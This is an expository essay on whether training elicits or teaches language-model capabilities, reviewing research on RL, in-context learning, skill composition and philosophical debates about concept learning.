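On the fifth view, training normally both elicits and teaches, as in the example of the new programming library. "Was it elicited or learned?" combines several questions, and their answers can differ even for one model and one training run.

When a model's accuracy rises from 30% to 60%, it may be solving problems it could never solve before, or solving more reliably the ones it used to solve occasionally. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction and adds a third question for models that can search for documents, which is whether more searches per attempt let them solve new problems. For example, a model that doesn't know who directed a film needs two searches to find the director's nationality, because the second search has to include the name found by the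 first. No number of attempts with one search each would be enough. The paper therefore measures pass@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows up to T rounds of search.

Zhai and colleagues trained a model with seven billion parameters by reinforcement learning on 200 questions, then gave it and the original model 64 attempts at each test problem, with up to five searches per attempt. Of 100 questions like the one about the director, the trained model solved 81 at least once and the original solved 77. The trained model gained five questions and lost one. They conclude that training expanded what the model could do. This is weak evidence, because the model also gained three problems and lost three on 100 mathematics problems, a subject the training left out. Their account of how the model improved is more useful to the fifth view. They report that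 training shifted the model towards strategies it already used, and that most of the improvement was in how it used the documents it found. So the same training looks like learning if we ask which problems the model can solve, and like elicitation if we ask where its strategies came from.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) also gives two answers. A model answered 29 school mathematics problems correctly only after training, but the base model solved each of them within 64 tries. When the researchers trained for 2,000 more steps, however, accuracy under lenient marking rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which they count as a modest gain in reasoning on top of a larger gain in formatting.

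### Two measurements of the base model

Qu argues that whether reinforcement learning creates new capabilities depends on the base model's state. She proposes measuring that state in two ways before training starts.

The first measurement, effective full-solution support, is how readily the model produces complete correct solutions within a feasible budget. She estimates it by pass@K, where K is the largest number of samples the researcher can afford. The second, atomic primitive coverage, is how well the model carries out each component skill, or primitive, when it doesn't have to combine them. The researcher supplies the correct intermediate result and says which operation comes next. If qⱼ is the model's chance of getting step j right under these conditions, then

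coverage = the smallest of q₁, q₂, …, qₘ

Qu uses the smallest value because one unreliable step can ruin a solution.

Her experiments use two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applying F and then G to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. She tests support by asking for the final string, and tests G alone by supplying 82134 and asking for the next step.

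| Complete solutions appear | Each component works alone | Regime | What Qu expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Amplification | Reinforcement learning makes success more reliable, mostly on the first try |
| Rarely or never | Yes | Composition-limited | It can teach the combination only if some attempts succeed and earn a reward |
| Rarely or never | No | Acquisition-limited | The model probably needs other training in the missing skills first |
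| Yes | No | Diagnostic mismatch | Something is probably wrong with the measurements |

The last row is odd because a model shouldn't be able to solve problems reliably without the skills they require. Qu recommends reading the successful solutions. If they use an unexpected method, the list of components was wrong, and if they use the expected one, the tests of the components were faulty. If the reasoning doesn't support the answer, the model may have memorised it or used a shortcut, and she wouldn't expect the success to carry over to other problems.

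Under Qu's protocol, researchers get reference solutions from people, a stronger model or a program, but not from the trained model. They check these solutions, split them into steps, take both measurements and assign a regime before seeing any training results. They can also give the model the first t steps of a correct solution and measure the rate, H(t), at which it completes the rest. The benefit of the help is H(t) − H(0), and she takes a large benefit as consistent with difficulty in combining skills.

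It is also consistent with occasional slips. A model that gets each of 100 steps right 90% of the time, independently, has a coverage of 0.9 but completes the problem only about once in 38,000 tries. Given the first 90 steps, it would finish 35% of the time. The protocol would probably class it as composition-limited, even though it can always identify the next step.

Qu calls the original question ill-posed in the abstract, but the answer's dependence on the base model isn't enough to make it so. The question still has an answer for any particular model, and supporters of the first view also ask about a particular pretrained model. Her better argument is that the two measurements can disagree. Even for one model and one task, the model may already have been able to do every part of the task but not the whole.

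### Results from three small models

Qu tested the framework on three models with one to two billion parameters. She trained copies of each on different mixtures of single operations and combinations of two to four operations. She then trained every copy with the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only completely correct solutions. The table gives the percentage of 150 new combinations that the models solved on a single try, before and after reinforcement learning.

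| Earlier training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 combinations | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

The models that had practised F and G separately carried out each operation almost perfectly, but none of them solved a single test combination in 64 tries. Reinforcement learning then raised one of them, Gemma, to 47.6% and didn't improve the other two. Qu later looked for the reason and found that Gemma had been able to solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries. If it solved each of them only once, its success rate was about one in 21,000 attempts. At that rate, the 9,600 attempts in the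 test would more often than not have produced no successes. All three models had similar results on the separate operations and on the combinations, so those results couldn't be used to predict which model would improve.

The models trained on F and then on 300 combinations are a bigger problem for the framework. They had seen G only inside combinations, and when Qu tested them on G alone, they scored 0% or 1%. By her measurements they lacked a necessary skill, yet they used G in some complete solutions. Reinforcement learning also raised their scores considerably. She replies that testing skills in isolation can miss those that are available only in context. Elga and Rayo would give G two rows in an access table, one for G alone and one for G within a combination.

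Qu acknowledges that her results don't establish that coverage predicts anything beyond what support already predicts. Before reinforcement learning, a version of Qwen2.5 trained on F and 300 combinations had 1% coverage and solved 9.3% of the test problems within 64 tries. Another version, trained on F, G and 100 combinations, had 100% coverage and solved 7.3%. After reinforcement learning, the version with 1% coverage did slightly better, at 39.9% against 31.1%. One comparison can't settle whether coverage adds anything, but so far support accounts for most of the predictive power. Support closely resembles Li and Liu's accessible support, which also depends on a budget.

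### Do examples in a prompt teach a task?

Researchers had already split a similar question in two. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, left open whether examples in a prompt teach the model a new task or help it recognise one from training, and placed the possibilities on a spectrum. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) explored the second possibility. When GPT-3 failed at translation without examples, it often hadn't attempted to translate at all, so the examples may mainly have shown it what to do.

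Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguished task recognition from task learning and tested each separately. Some prompts gave the example texts random labels, such as "positive" on a hostile film review. These examples can help a model recognise the task but can't teach it which label is right. Other prompts gave no instructions and consistently replaced each label with an arbitrary symbol, so the model had to learn what each symbol stood for. Across 16 classification datasets, even the smallest models beat chance with random labels, and larger models or more examples barely helped. With symbols, scores rose with both model size and the number of examples. Given 16 examples, two of the largest models did as well with symbols as with ordinary labels. Whether examples teach a model therefore depends on which of the two abilities we mean.

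Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) object in *ICL CIPHERS* that a model can still recognise a familiar task when the product reviews it is given are readable. They replaced many of the words in the reviews, either consistently, so that "love" always became "today", or with a new random word each time. Only the consistent substitutions can be learned. With 20 example reviews, Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.3% on the consistent version and 64.7% on the random one. With 50 examples, it scored 82.6% and 72.5%. Most other tasks and models showed smaller gaps, and a few showed none. The model can't have known these substitutions from pretraining, though it may already have known how to work out substitutions.

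*Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (Lin and Lee, 2024) treats recognition and learning as two effects of one calculation. It assumes that pretraining tasks come in groups, and that an ideal model uses each example both to infer which group the task belongs to and to adjust its estimate of the task within that group.

Suppose each task is to multiply a number by some slope. In pretraining, half of the slopes were close to 1 and half were close to −1, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each group, and the answers included random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The new task has a slope of 1.4, and its first example pairs the input 1 with the answer 1.4. By Bayes' rule, this example makes the odds more than 15,000 to 1 that the task belongs to the positive group, but it moves the estimated slope within that group only from 1 to 1.06. After 25 such examples, the estimate reaches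 1.32. The first example looks like recognition and the later ones look like learning, but the same rule governs both, and there is no point at which recognition stops and learning starts.

Lin and Lee predicted from this account that examples with wrong labels would help at first, by identifying the task, but would later hurt performance, as the model began to learn the wrong labels. They found this pattern in several language models, including GPT-4.

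Two different mechanisms can still implement the same rule. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) found that some attention heads mainly steer a model towards the set of possible labels, while largely different ones steer it towards the correct label. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) trained small networks on sequences generated by a fixed set of random processes. Networks trained on few processes learned to identify which one had produced a sequence, and failed on new processes. Networks trained on many processes used a different internal circuit to infer the pattern from the sequence itself. The question of whether such a network recognises a process or works it out has a definite answer, because the researchers chose the training processes and could trace the circuits.

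*Unveiling In-Context Learning* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2024) is closest to Qu's framework. It places each case on one continuous axis for how clearly the model recognises the task and another for how similar the examples are to the question. A model that recognises the task gets most of the benefit from a single example. If it doesn't recognise the task, it tends to copy the label of a similar example, or of the first example if none is similar.

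### Does the old question come back?

Coverage depends on how researchers divide a task into components. If they treat the whole solution as one component, coverage is the success rate on the whole task, and no model can be composition-limited. If the components are as small as writing a single digit, nearly every model can do all of them, and nearly every failure is a failure of composition.

Realistic ways of dividing a task can also give conflicting results. In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) gave a small model two plans for adding seven-digit numbers. One used steps the model had practised, such as adding six-digit numbers and multiplying by ten. The other included further seven-digit additions, which the model couldn't do reliably, and it did worse following that plan than answering directly. The same model therefore has high coverage under one plan and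 low coverage under the other. Qu replies that researchers should consider all the valid divisions, and test again if the model's solutions reveal a new one. This is practical for strings of digits, but she accepts that ordinary reasoning tasks have less clearly defined components.

Both of her axes are also continuous. Qu says that the regimes are not hard categories, and that their boundaries depend on the training method, the number of attempts, the checker and the task. She says researchers should choose thresholds before training and report how other choices would change the result, though she has no principled way to choose them. Researchers don't need a threshold if they report the numbers themselves, as with program length. The view also doesn't need a single correct list of questions. *CapTrack* (2026) separates what a model is able to do (CAN), what it does by default (WILL) and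 how reliably it carries tasks out (HOW), and allows that other divisions are possible.

A more serious objection is that we can still ask of each component whether training elicited it or taught it. The models that Qu trained on F alone scored 0% on G, and those that also practised G scored 100%. This looks like learning, but models of this size can very probably add 3 to a digit already, so the practice may have taught them little more than what "G" stands for. Pan and colleagues have the same problem, and concede that what they call task learning may partly be an advanced form of task recognition.

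Qu doesn't need to settle this, because she wants to predict what further training will achieve, and that depends on whether the model can carry out G now, not on how it came to do so. An evaluator looking for a dangerous skill needs to know more, since a failed test of one component leaves her with the same doubt as a failed test of the whole task. Even if she could show that the model already had every component, she would still have to decide whether a new combination of them was a new skill.

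## Whether combining old skills counts as learning a new one

Suppose the evaluator finds that a model can carry out every step of a dangerous procedure but has never put the steps together, and that further training gets it to do so. A simple rule that combinations of old skills are always new, or never new, would not help her decide whether this skill is new.

If combinations are never new, almost nothing is. Combinatory logic, a formal system from the 1920s, has just two primitive operations:

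K x y = x

S x y z = x z (y z)

K takes two inputs and returns the first. S takes three inputs, x, y and z. It applies x to z, then applies the result to whatever y returns for z. Combining S and K makes new operations. For example, S K K x turns into K x (K x), which turns into x, so S K K returns any input unchanged. Longer combinations can express every procedure that a computer can carry out. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) gives an even simpler example, a row of black and white squares with eight rules for recolouring each square according to its neighbours. This system can also express every computation. If combining old skills didn't count as learning a new one, anything that could apply S and K would already be able to play chess and translate French.

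If every combination of old skills counts as a new skill, a model learns one whenever it answers an unfamiliar question. Its training data probably doesn't include anyone adding 48,213 to 7,906 or asking for a limerick about Peruvian tax law, so doing either would count as learning, even though the model's weights stay the same.

### Fodor's argument that nobody learns a concept

The philosopher Jerry Fodor defended something close to the first rule for human concepts, beginning with *The Language of Thought* (1975). In a typical experiment on concept learning, a psychologist shows someone coloured shapes and calls some of them "daxes". The learner has to work out that a dax is anything small or red. Fodor thought she could do this only by forming and testing hypotheses. But to form the right one, she must already have the concepts "small", "red" and "or". The examples change only how strongly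 she believes each hypothesis.

To learn a primitive concept, one that can't be defined in terms of others, a learner would already need to have it, because any hypothesis about what it means would have to contain it. Fodor concluded that learning can't expand what a mind can express. Rule and Piantadosi compare this to Python, since no program written in Python expands what the language can express.

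In 1981 Fodor added that attempts to define everyday concepts in simpler terms had nearly always failed. If the concept "carburettor" isn't built from simpler ones, nobody learns it, and experience can only trigger it. He admitted, "I am not convinced myself." His 2008 argument didn't depend on the claim about definitions. He argued that anyone who can think of something as green or triangular already has the concept "green or triangular", so people can't learn even combinations. Margolis and Laurence explain in *Learning Matters* that he avoided the conclusion that all concepts are innate by saying that people acquire them through purely biological processes.

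Triggering is Fodor's counterpart to elicitation, and his argument also applies to language models. The design of a neural network sets the possible values of its weights before training, and training only selects among them. By Fodor's reasoning, pretraining a random network on French text would not teach it French. We reached the same absurd result earlier by counting any probability above zero as support.

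### What a learner could consider and what it does consider

Perfors (2012), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, replies by distinguishing two sets of hypotheses. The latent set contains every hypothesis the learner can represent, and the explicit set contains those it is currently considering. An English typewriter with unlimited paper could produce *The Tempest*, but nobody can read or edit the play until someone types it. Learning means moving hypotheses from the latent set to the explicit one and testing them there.

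Learning can't add anything to the latent set of hypotheses. If we could explain how a new hypothesis entered the set, we would be describing a process, and the possible results of that process would form a larger latent set. The only alternative is for hypotheses to appear at random. Perfors therefore calls Fodor's point "true but trivial". All our concepts are innate in the sense that the brain can represent them, but this doesn't mean they were always available for thinking.

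Carey (2014), in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, draws a similar distinction in reply to the philosopher Georges Rey. In Rey's terms, people possess a concept if they could come to use it, and the concept is manifest if they can use it now. Carey calls this kind of possession "unproblematic, but empty", since even Fodor's fiercest opponents agree that people could acquire the concepts they later acquire.

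But she denies that the concepts we could acquire form a ready-made set of hypotheses from which we choose. Indigo buntings migrate at night and find north by the stars. As nestlings, they watch the sky turn and store the pattern of stars around its centre of rotation. When researchers make a planetarium sky turn around a different point, the birds later treat that point as north. A nestling could therefore learn to treat any of a huge number of points as north, yet its brain doesn't represent these possibilities beforehand or compare them with one another. Rule and Piantadosi reply that the bird may only be filling in a detail, because its learning mechanism already specifies most of what it needs to navigate.

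Counting is a harder case because people can define it in terms of simpler operations. Piantadosi and colleagues wrote a program that learned to count up to ten by searching through more than 11,000 combinations of operations it already had. These included recognising sets of one to four things, removing a thing from a set and finding the next word in the list of numbers. Carey argues that children instead start by memorising "one, two, three, four" as a meaningless list and learning what "one" means. Some months later they learn "two", and then "three" and "four". Eventually they notice that moving one word along the list goes with adding one thing to the set.

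She accepts that children might have everything they need to define the numbers, but doubts that they learn the numbers by constructing definitions. Similarly, even if we can break a skill down into operations that a language model already had, the model may have acquired the skill in some way other than by combining them.

### Knowing the axioms and knowing the theorems

Deduction raises the same problem for knowledge of facts. A first-year student can know the axioms of arithmetic without knowing Fermat's Last Theorem, which plausibly follows from them. But according to one standard theory, we know whatever is true in every possibility that our information leaves open. Whatever follows from the axioms is true in every possibility where they are true, so the theory implies that the student already knows the theorem and can't learn it from a proof.

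Elga and Rayo illustrate what is wrong with the standard theory. In their example, Professor Moriarty gives Watson a difficult logic puzzle and will set off a bomb unless Watson solves it by noon, which is seconds away. The solution is on a note within easy reach. Watson should obviously look at the note, but the standard theory implies that he is already certain of the solution and has nothing to gain by looking.

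We might require people to know only the obvious consequences of what they know. But Elga and Rayo show that this weaker requirement leads back to the stronger one. Suppose A₁ obviously implies A₂, A₂ obviously implies A₃, and so on. Someone who respects each step never gives a later statement a lower probability than an earlier one:

q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ)

She must then be at least as confident of Aₙ as of A₁, even if Aₙ is the last line of a hundred-page proof. Similarly, someone can find each step in a chain of skills trivial and still be unable to complete the whole chain.

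Their solution uses access tables, in which each shift of attention makes another batch of obvious consequences available. In *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, Bjerring and Tang (2023) object, as Onofri does, that people would still know everything that follows from what they can access in a single condition. If someone knows that it is raining, that AC Milan's game will be cancelled if it rains, and that the rule for combining such statements is valid, she also knows that the game will be cancelled, and the same holds for every further step. Watson can fail to know the solution only if he never has all the premises and rules together, which is hard to believe if he has just read them on one page.

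Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, gives two examples in which someone has all the facts. He explained to his ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. A two-digit number with digits a and b equals

10a + b = 9a + (a + b)

and 9a is always divisible by 3, so only a + b matters. She already knew each step. The chess move that overlooks a checkmate is similar, since someone could show him the mistake by pointing out moves that he already knew were legal. He describes his problem as "one of access, not ignorance".

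Schwarz also points out that dividing the mind into fragments doesn't explain why people can often put two or three facts together but not seven or eight. The number of possible combinations may be part of the explanation. If a chess player has about 30 legal moves each turn, there are about 27,000 possible sequences for the next three moves and about 22 billion for the next seven. Someone who points out the right three moves gives the player nearly 15 bits of information about where to look, without adding anything new about the rules or the position.

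### What it takes to choose a combination

The same calculation works for skills. Suppose a model can carry out 24 operations on strings of five digits, such as reversing the string or adding 3 to its first digit. If any operation can follow any other or itself, there are 24 × 24 = 576 ordered pairs. Specifying one pair takes log₂ 576, or about 9.2 bits, and each further operation adds log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits.

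| Steps | Possible combinations | Bits needed to name one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 576 | 9.2 |
| 3 | 13,824 | 13.8 |
| 5 | about 8 million | 22.9 |
| 10 | about 6 × 10^13 | 45.8 |

These are upper limits, because different combinations can have the same effect. For example, reversing a string twice has the same effect as any other pair of operations that cancel out.

If the prompt is "reverse the string, then add 3 to the first digit", it supplies the 9.2 bits. The model may still not know how to combine operations in general, using the result of one as the input to the next. But this is a single procedure that works for every row of the table. If a model trains on 100 of the pairs and can then do the other 476, it hasn't learned 476 separate skills.

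If the prompt gives only examples of inputs and outputs, the model has to find the combination itself. A five-digit output can carry up to 16.6 bits of information, so one example might be enough to identify a pair, and three might be enough to identify a combination of ten steps. But even when the examples contain enough information, the search can be infeasible, because finding the ten steps could mean trying 6 × 10^13 possibilities.

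Rule and Piantadosi use the information needed for such a choice to measure how far someone possesses a concept c:

degree of possession = T(c) − R(c)

T(c) is the total information needed to specify the concept, and R(c) is how much of it the learner still has to get from outside. They illustrate this with word processors that can all produce the text of *The Hobbit*, which takes about 587,000 bits. With an ordinary keyboard, the user has to supply nearly all of them. If the program has an unlabelled button for each of the 19 chapters, the user only has to press the buttons in the right order, which takes 57 bits. With a button for each of the book's roughly 4,850 sentences, it takes about 52,400. (They give 36,316, but that figure uses natural logarithms, which don't count bits.)

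Both simple rules fail by this measure, because a short combination of complex skills is mostly old and a long combination of very simple ones is mostly new. Suppose each of the 24 operations takes 1,000 bits to specify. A model that can carry out the operations and combine them already has 2,000 of the 2,009 bits in a two-step skill, or 99.5%. A skill of 10,000 steps that uses all 24 operations needs 24,000 bits for the operations and about 45,850 for their order, if the order has no pattern that would shorten its description, so the model has only 34% of the bits. For a long program written in S and K, which take very few bits to specify, the model has almost none of them.

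### Four criteria for a new skill

An evaluator could call a combination new if the model can't find it within a stated budget. As with the ten-step solution earlier, checking every step shortens a blind search, here to at most 240 attempts instead of 6 × 10^13. This criterion favours the second view, that knowledge is relative to the readout, because the result depends on the budget and the checker. Program length doesn't measure the search, even with a limit on running time. But the amount of search alone gives the wrong answer when the prompt names the combination, because the model then has nothing to search for and the skill counts as old even if the model can't carry it out.

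Reliability is another candidate. Rule and Piantadosi describe an argument by the philosopher Michael Deigan about learners that pick hypotheses at random. Such a learner may find the right hypothesis once and then take a very long time to find it again, unless it stores the hypothesis under a label. Deigan concludes that having a concept means being able to consider it reliably. A model that picks pairs at random chooses the right one once in 576 attempts on average. If training raises this to one in two, the information needed to settle the choice falls from 9.2 bits to 1. Reliability therefore supports the third view, that the difference is one of degree, and we can measure that difference in bits, as we do program length. However, reliability also rises when a model that could already choose the right steps makes fewer mistakes in carrying them out.

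We could instead ask whether the model can use the combination as a single step in something larger. Rule and Piantadosi imagine a mind that can combine at most five symbols, so it cannot form a thought that requires six. If it names two groups of three symbols, it can express the same thought with two. In our example, giving a pair of operations its own name makes it a 25th operation. Specifying that pair then takes 4.6 bits instead of 9.2, but every other step takes 0.06 bits more because there are more operations to choose from.

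This criterion fits the first view, since whether a model has stored a combination as a unit is a fact about its contents. It also gives the fourth view some support, because a thought that was impossible becomes possible once the combination is named. But the limit of five symbols may depend on the readout. A model that can write down its intermediate results might manage six steps without storing any combination of them as a unit.

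The last criterion is transfer to other primitives. The evaluator could train a model on the 144 pairs that use only 12 of the operations, then test it on the 144 pairs that use only the other 12. If the model succeeds, it can combine operations in general. If it fails on the new pairs although it can do each operation alone, it probably learned the training pairs one by one. This favours the fifth view, because it separates learning a particular combination from learning to combine. Perfors makes a similar point about levels of learning. Typing another page and fitting a Cyrillic keyboard both produce a new document, but the keyboard makes a new range of documents possible. Success still wouldn't show that training taught the model to combine, since the model may already have had that ability and training may only have elicited it.

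The four criteria can disagree about a single result. Suppose that after this training, the prompt names a pair of the untrained operations and the model carries it out correctly, though it always failed before. The pair is not new by the search criterion, because the prompt named it, but it is new by the reliability criterion. By the third criterion, it isn't a new unit until the model can use it as one step in a longer procedure. By the transfer criterion, only the ability to combine operations could be new.

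## What experiments on combined skills show

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran something close to the transfer test in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They taught a language model 25 operations on strings, trained it with reinforcement learning on pairs drawn from some of them, and tested it on combinations of the others. They conclude that reinforcement learning teaches new skills by composing old ones. Other experiments have found similar gains in some settings and none in others.

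### String functions, singly and in pairs

The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has eight billion parameters and could already follow instructions. The operations were short Python functions with meaningless names such as func_16, and they did things like remove vowels, reverse a string or delete repeated letters. In the first stage, the model solved problems that used only one function, with that function's definition in the prompt. Yuan and colleagues kept the correct solutions, deleted the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the result, so that it had to remember what each name meant.

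In the second stage, the model had to work out the result of nested functions without seeing their definitions. For example, deleting the duplicate letter in "tiheass" and reversing the rest gives "saehit". Reinforcement learning rewarded only the correct final string. For comparison, the team tried rejection fine-tuning, in which a model trains on its own correct solutions. The table gives scores on functions that the second stage left out.

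| Second-stage training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions also raised the score on four nested functions from 1% to 15%, although the model had never trained on more than two.

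The model trained on single functions got about 90% of them right. If it had applied one function after the other, with independent mistakes, it would have solved about 81% of the pairs. It solved fewer than a quarter, so it was missing something besides the functions. String length may have been part of the problem. The first stage used inputs of 3 to 10 letters, and some functions double a string or put brackets around every letter, so the second function often received a longer input than the model had practised on.

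After training on pairs, the model scored 64% on pairs, which corresponds to 80% per function and would predict 51% on three functions. It scored about half that. The model had therefore picked up something that worked on longer chains and on functions outside the training pairs, though not equally well at every depth.

Yuan and colleagues used another model to sort the answers to three-function problems by type of mistake. Before training on pairs, more than half of the failures ignored the nesting, such as by explaining only one of the functions, and more than a third misread it. After training, no answer ignored the nesting, and most of the remaining mistakes were in carrying out a single function.

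They take this as evidence of a new skill, but the model could also have begun using a skill it already had. Llama was pretrained on a lot of computer code, where nested functions are common. The first stage then trained it on about 116,000 solutions that each involved one function. This may have taught it to treat every problem as involving only one, just as Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning can cover up an older skill. If so, reinforcement learning brought the older skill back. Testing the original Llama on nested functions, with their definitions in the prompt, would help show which happened.

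The team also tested the model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 99 from 95, 14 and 18. A version of the model that had learned the string functions and two-number Countdown puzzles solved about 17% of the three-number puzzles. It solved 20% after reinforcement learning on single string functions, and 35% after reinforcement learning that included pairs of them. The improvement is surprising because the string training contained no arithmetic.

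A version trained on strings but not on Countdown failed completely. Yuan and colleagues conclude that a model can transfer the ability to combine skills to another task only if it has learned that task's individual skills. But Llama could add and subtract before any of this training, so its complete failure suggests that the string training had suppressed some of its abilities or that it couldn't give its answer in the right format.

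Their experiment also reproduces the result that led Yue and colleagues to doubt that reinforcement learning teaches anything. On single functions and pairs, the trained model's advantage over the starting model shrank as both got more tries. On five nested functions, it grew from 4 percentage points with one try to about 25 with 1,024. The shrinking therefore seems specific to problems that the starting model can already solve with enough tries.

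### Shortcuts in an invented grammar

Nobody knows exactly what Llama had learned from its pretraining text about combining functions. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by pretraining a small model from scratch on an invented grammar with 20 letters. Its rules expand a letter into a longer string or contract the string back into the letter. The pretraining text consisted of chains of steps, each applying one randomly chosen rule, with no particular end point.

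Suppose that the rules contract ba to d, and de to a. The word bae then takes two steps to become a single letter:

bae → de → a

A model could also write bae → a in one step, which Abdulsalam and colleagues call a macro contraction. A parallel contraction shortens two separate parts of a word at once. The pretraining text contained neither type of contraction.

They then used reinforcement learning to train the model to reduce long words to a given letter in at most 256 tokens. Single steps fit within the limit only at the easiest of five levels, so at the other levels the model has to compress some of them. Even with 1,024 tries per problem, the pretrained model solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems at those levels within 16 tries.

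The length limit matters here, as it did in *What Outcome RL Buys*. The harder levels are hard because an ordinary solution exceeds the limit, and with a higher limit the pretrained model might have reached the same letters one step at a time. So the experiment is better evidence that the model learned a shorter procedure than that it learned to solve words it couldn't have solved before. But bae → a is still new if the criterion is whether the model uses a combination as a single unit.

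The shortcuts came late in training. The model first got better at single contractions, then began to join them into macro and parallel contractions, many of them valid, and finally settled on a stable set that it used repeatedly.

Rejection fine-tuning improved the model quickly at first and then stalled, because it also produced many false shortcuts. The reward checked only that an answer was properly laid out and ended with the right letter, so an answer that broke the rules along the way could still earn it. Rejection fine-tuning copies everything in a rewarded answer. The form of reinforcement learning in this experiment also compares rewarded answers with failed ones. Suppose that the model makes G attempts at a problem and n succeed, and that some kind of step appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. Ignoring some details of the training method, reinforcement learning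 makes the step more likely when

k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n) > 0

Suppose two of four attempts succeed, and a false shortcut appears in one success and both failures. Its rate among successes minus its rate among failures is 1/2 − 2/2 = −1/2. Reinforcement learning then makes the shortcut less likely, while rejection fine-tuning trains the model to imitate it in half of the examples. Reinforcement learning has this effect only because false shortcuts tend to lead to failure. If they reliably produced the right letter, it would make them more likely too.

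The team also varied the pretraining text. In versions where contractions were rare, reinforcement learning never reliably led to shortcuts. In another version, contractions were as common as in one that did lead to shortcuts, but they came one after another less often. The model trained on that version did about as badly as one that had seen few contractions. So practice with the individual rules was not enough, and the model also needed to have seen runs of contractions in which each step started from the result of the last.

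To test whether the same thing happens in a real language model, Abdulsalam and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logical circuits. They gave the logical operations arbitrary names and used solved examples to teach the model what each one did and how to remove one at a time. For example, B xor B is always 0, and A xor 0 is A, so A xor (B xor B) simplifies to A in two steps, or in one step with a shortcut. The solved examples contained none of the shortcuts that the team later looked for.

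Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 39 of the 40 circuits that could be worked through one step at a time within the 128-token limit. It rarely solved longer circuits, even in 1,024 tries. After reinforcement learning, it solved 57 of 160 longer circuits within 16 tries, and each solution contained a valid shortcut.

The shortcuts also worked with new variables. In all 42 test circuits where they were relevant, the model correctly applied two shortcuts that the training problems had required. It also correctly applied a third, which simplifies X or (Y xor Y) to X, in 7 of 9 cases, although the training problems had never required it. It failed to apply a fourth, which simplifies (X and Y) or X to X, in any of 11 cases. The first three shortcuts remove a part of the circuit whose value is constant, but the fourth doesn't. The model seems to have learned an operation more general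 than any string it had seen, but much less general than simplifying logic.

### When practice with the parts is not enough

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) report a result that they say is in tension with that of Yuan and colleagues. Krishnamurthy and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct a form of arithmetic with 11 numbers, disguised by arbitrary symbols. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. They then used reinforcement learning on chains of three to five such problems, in which each answer goes into the next problem.

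Reinforcement learning substantially improved the model's scores on the longer chains when the earlier solved examples had included chains of two problems. Without those two-problem chains, it made no difference, although the model could solve the separate problems. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can extend the ability to combine skills but "does not learn composition from scratch".

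In another of their experiments, reinforcement learning mostly selected between two methods that the model already used, one working forwards through the operations and the other backwards from the result. A model that had seen both methods, but chose between them at random, scored 47.0% on long problems. Reinforcement learning raised this to 95.7%, largely by getting the model to use the right method for each type of problem. It raised the score of a model that had seen only the forward method from 57.0% to 58.3%.

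In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on Yuan and colleagues' string functions, one or two at a time, and then used reinforcement learning to try to teach it to apply five in a row. The network never produced a correct answer during this training, so there was nothing to reward, and its score was still 0% after 80 million tokens.

They then had the network solve one function at a time while a program passed each answer to the next function. This produced 512 complete solutions, 77% of them correct. Briefly fine-tuning the network on all 512, including the incorrect ones, raised the score on five functions from 0% to 11.5%. Reinforcement learning now had some correct answers to reward, and it raised the score to 19.2%. The network itself had produced everything in the 512 solutions except the instructions for splitting up the problem.

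Shin and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-2B to write pipelines, sequences of computer commands in which each command works on the output of the one before. The model had already practised each of the 119 commands on its own. When a request had several steps, it wrote only one command about 70% of the time, much as Llama had ignored nested functions. One round of training on pairs mostly taught it to write the right number of commands. Its scores on longer pipelines kept rising in later rounds, even among pipelines whose individual commands it could already write correctly. The model may at first have mainly learned what the requests were asking for, but in later rounds it was also getting better at combining commands.

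Shin and colleagues left 30 of the commands out of the combined training. After three rounds, the model solved 88% of test pipelines made from the other commands, 73% of those with one left-out command and 46% of those made only from left-out commands. By the transfer criterion, it had learned something about combining commands in general and something about the particular commands it had combined.

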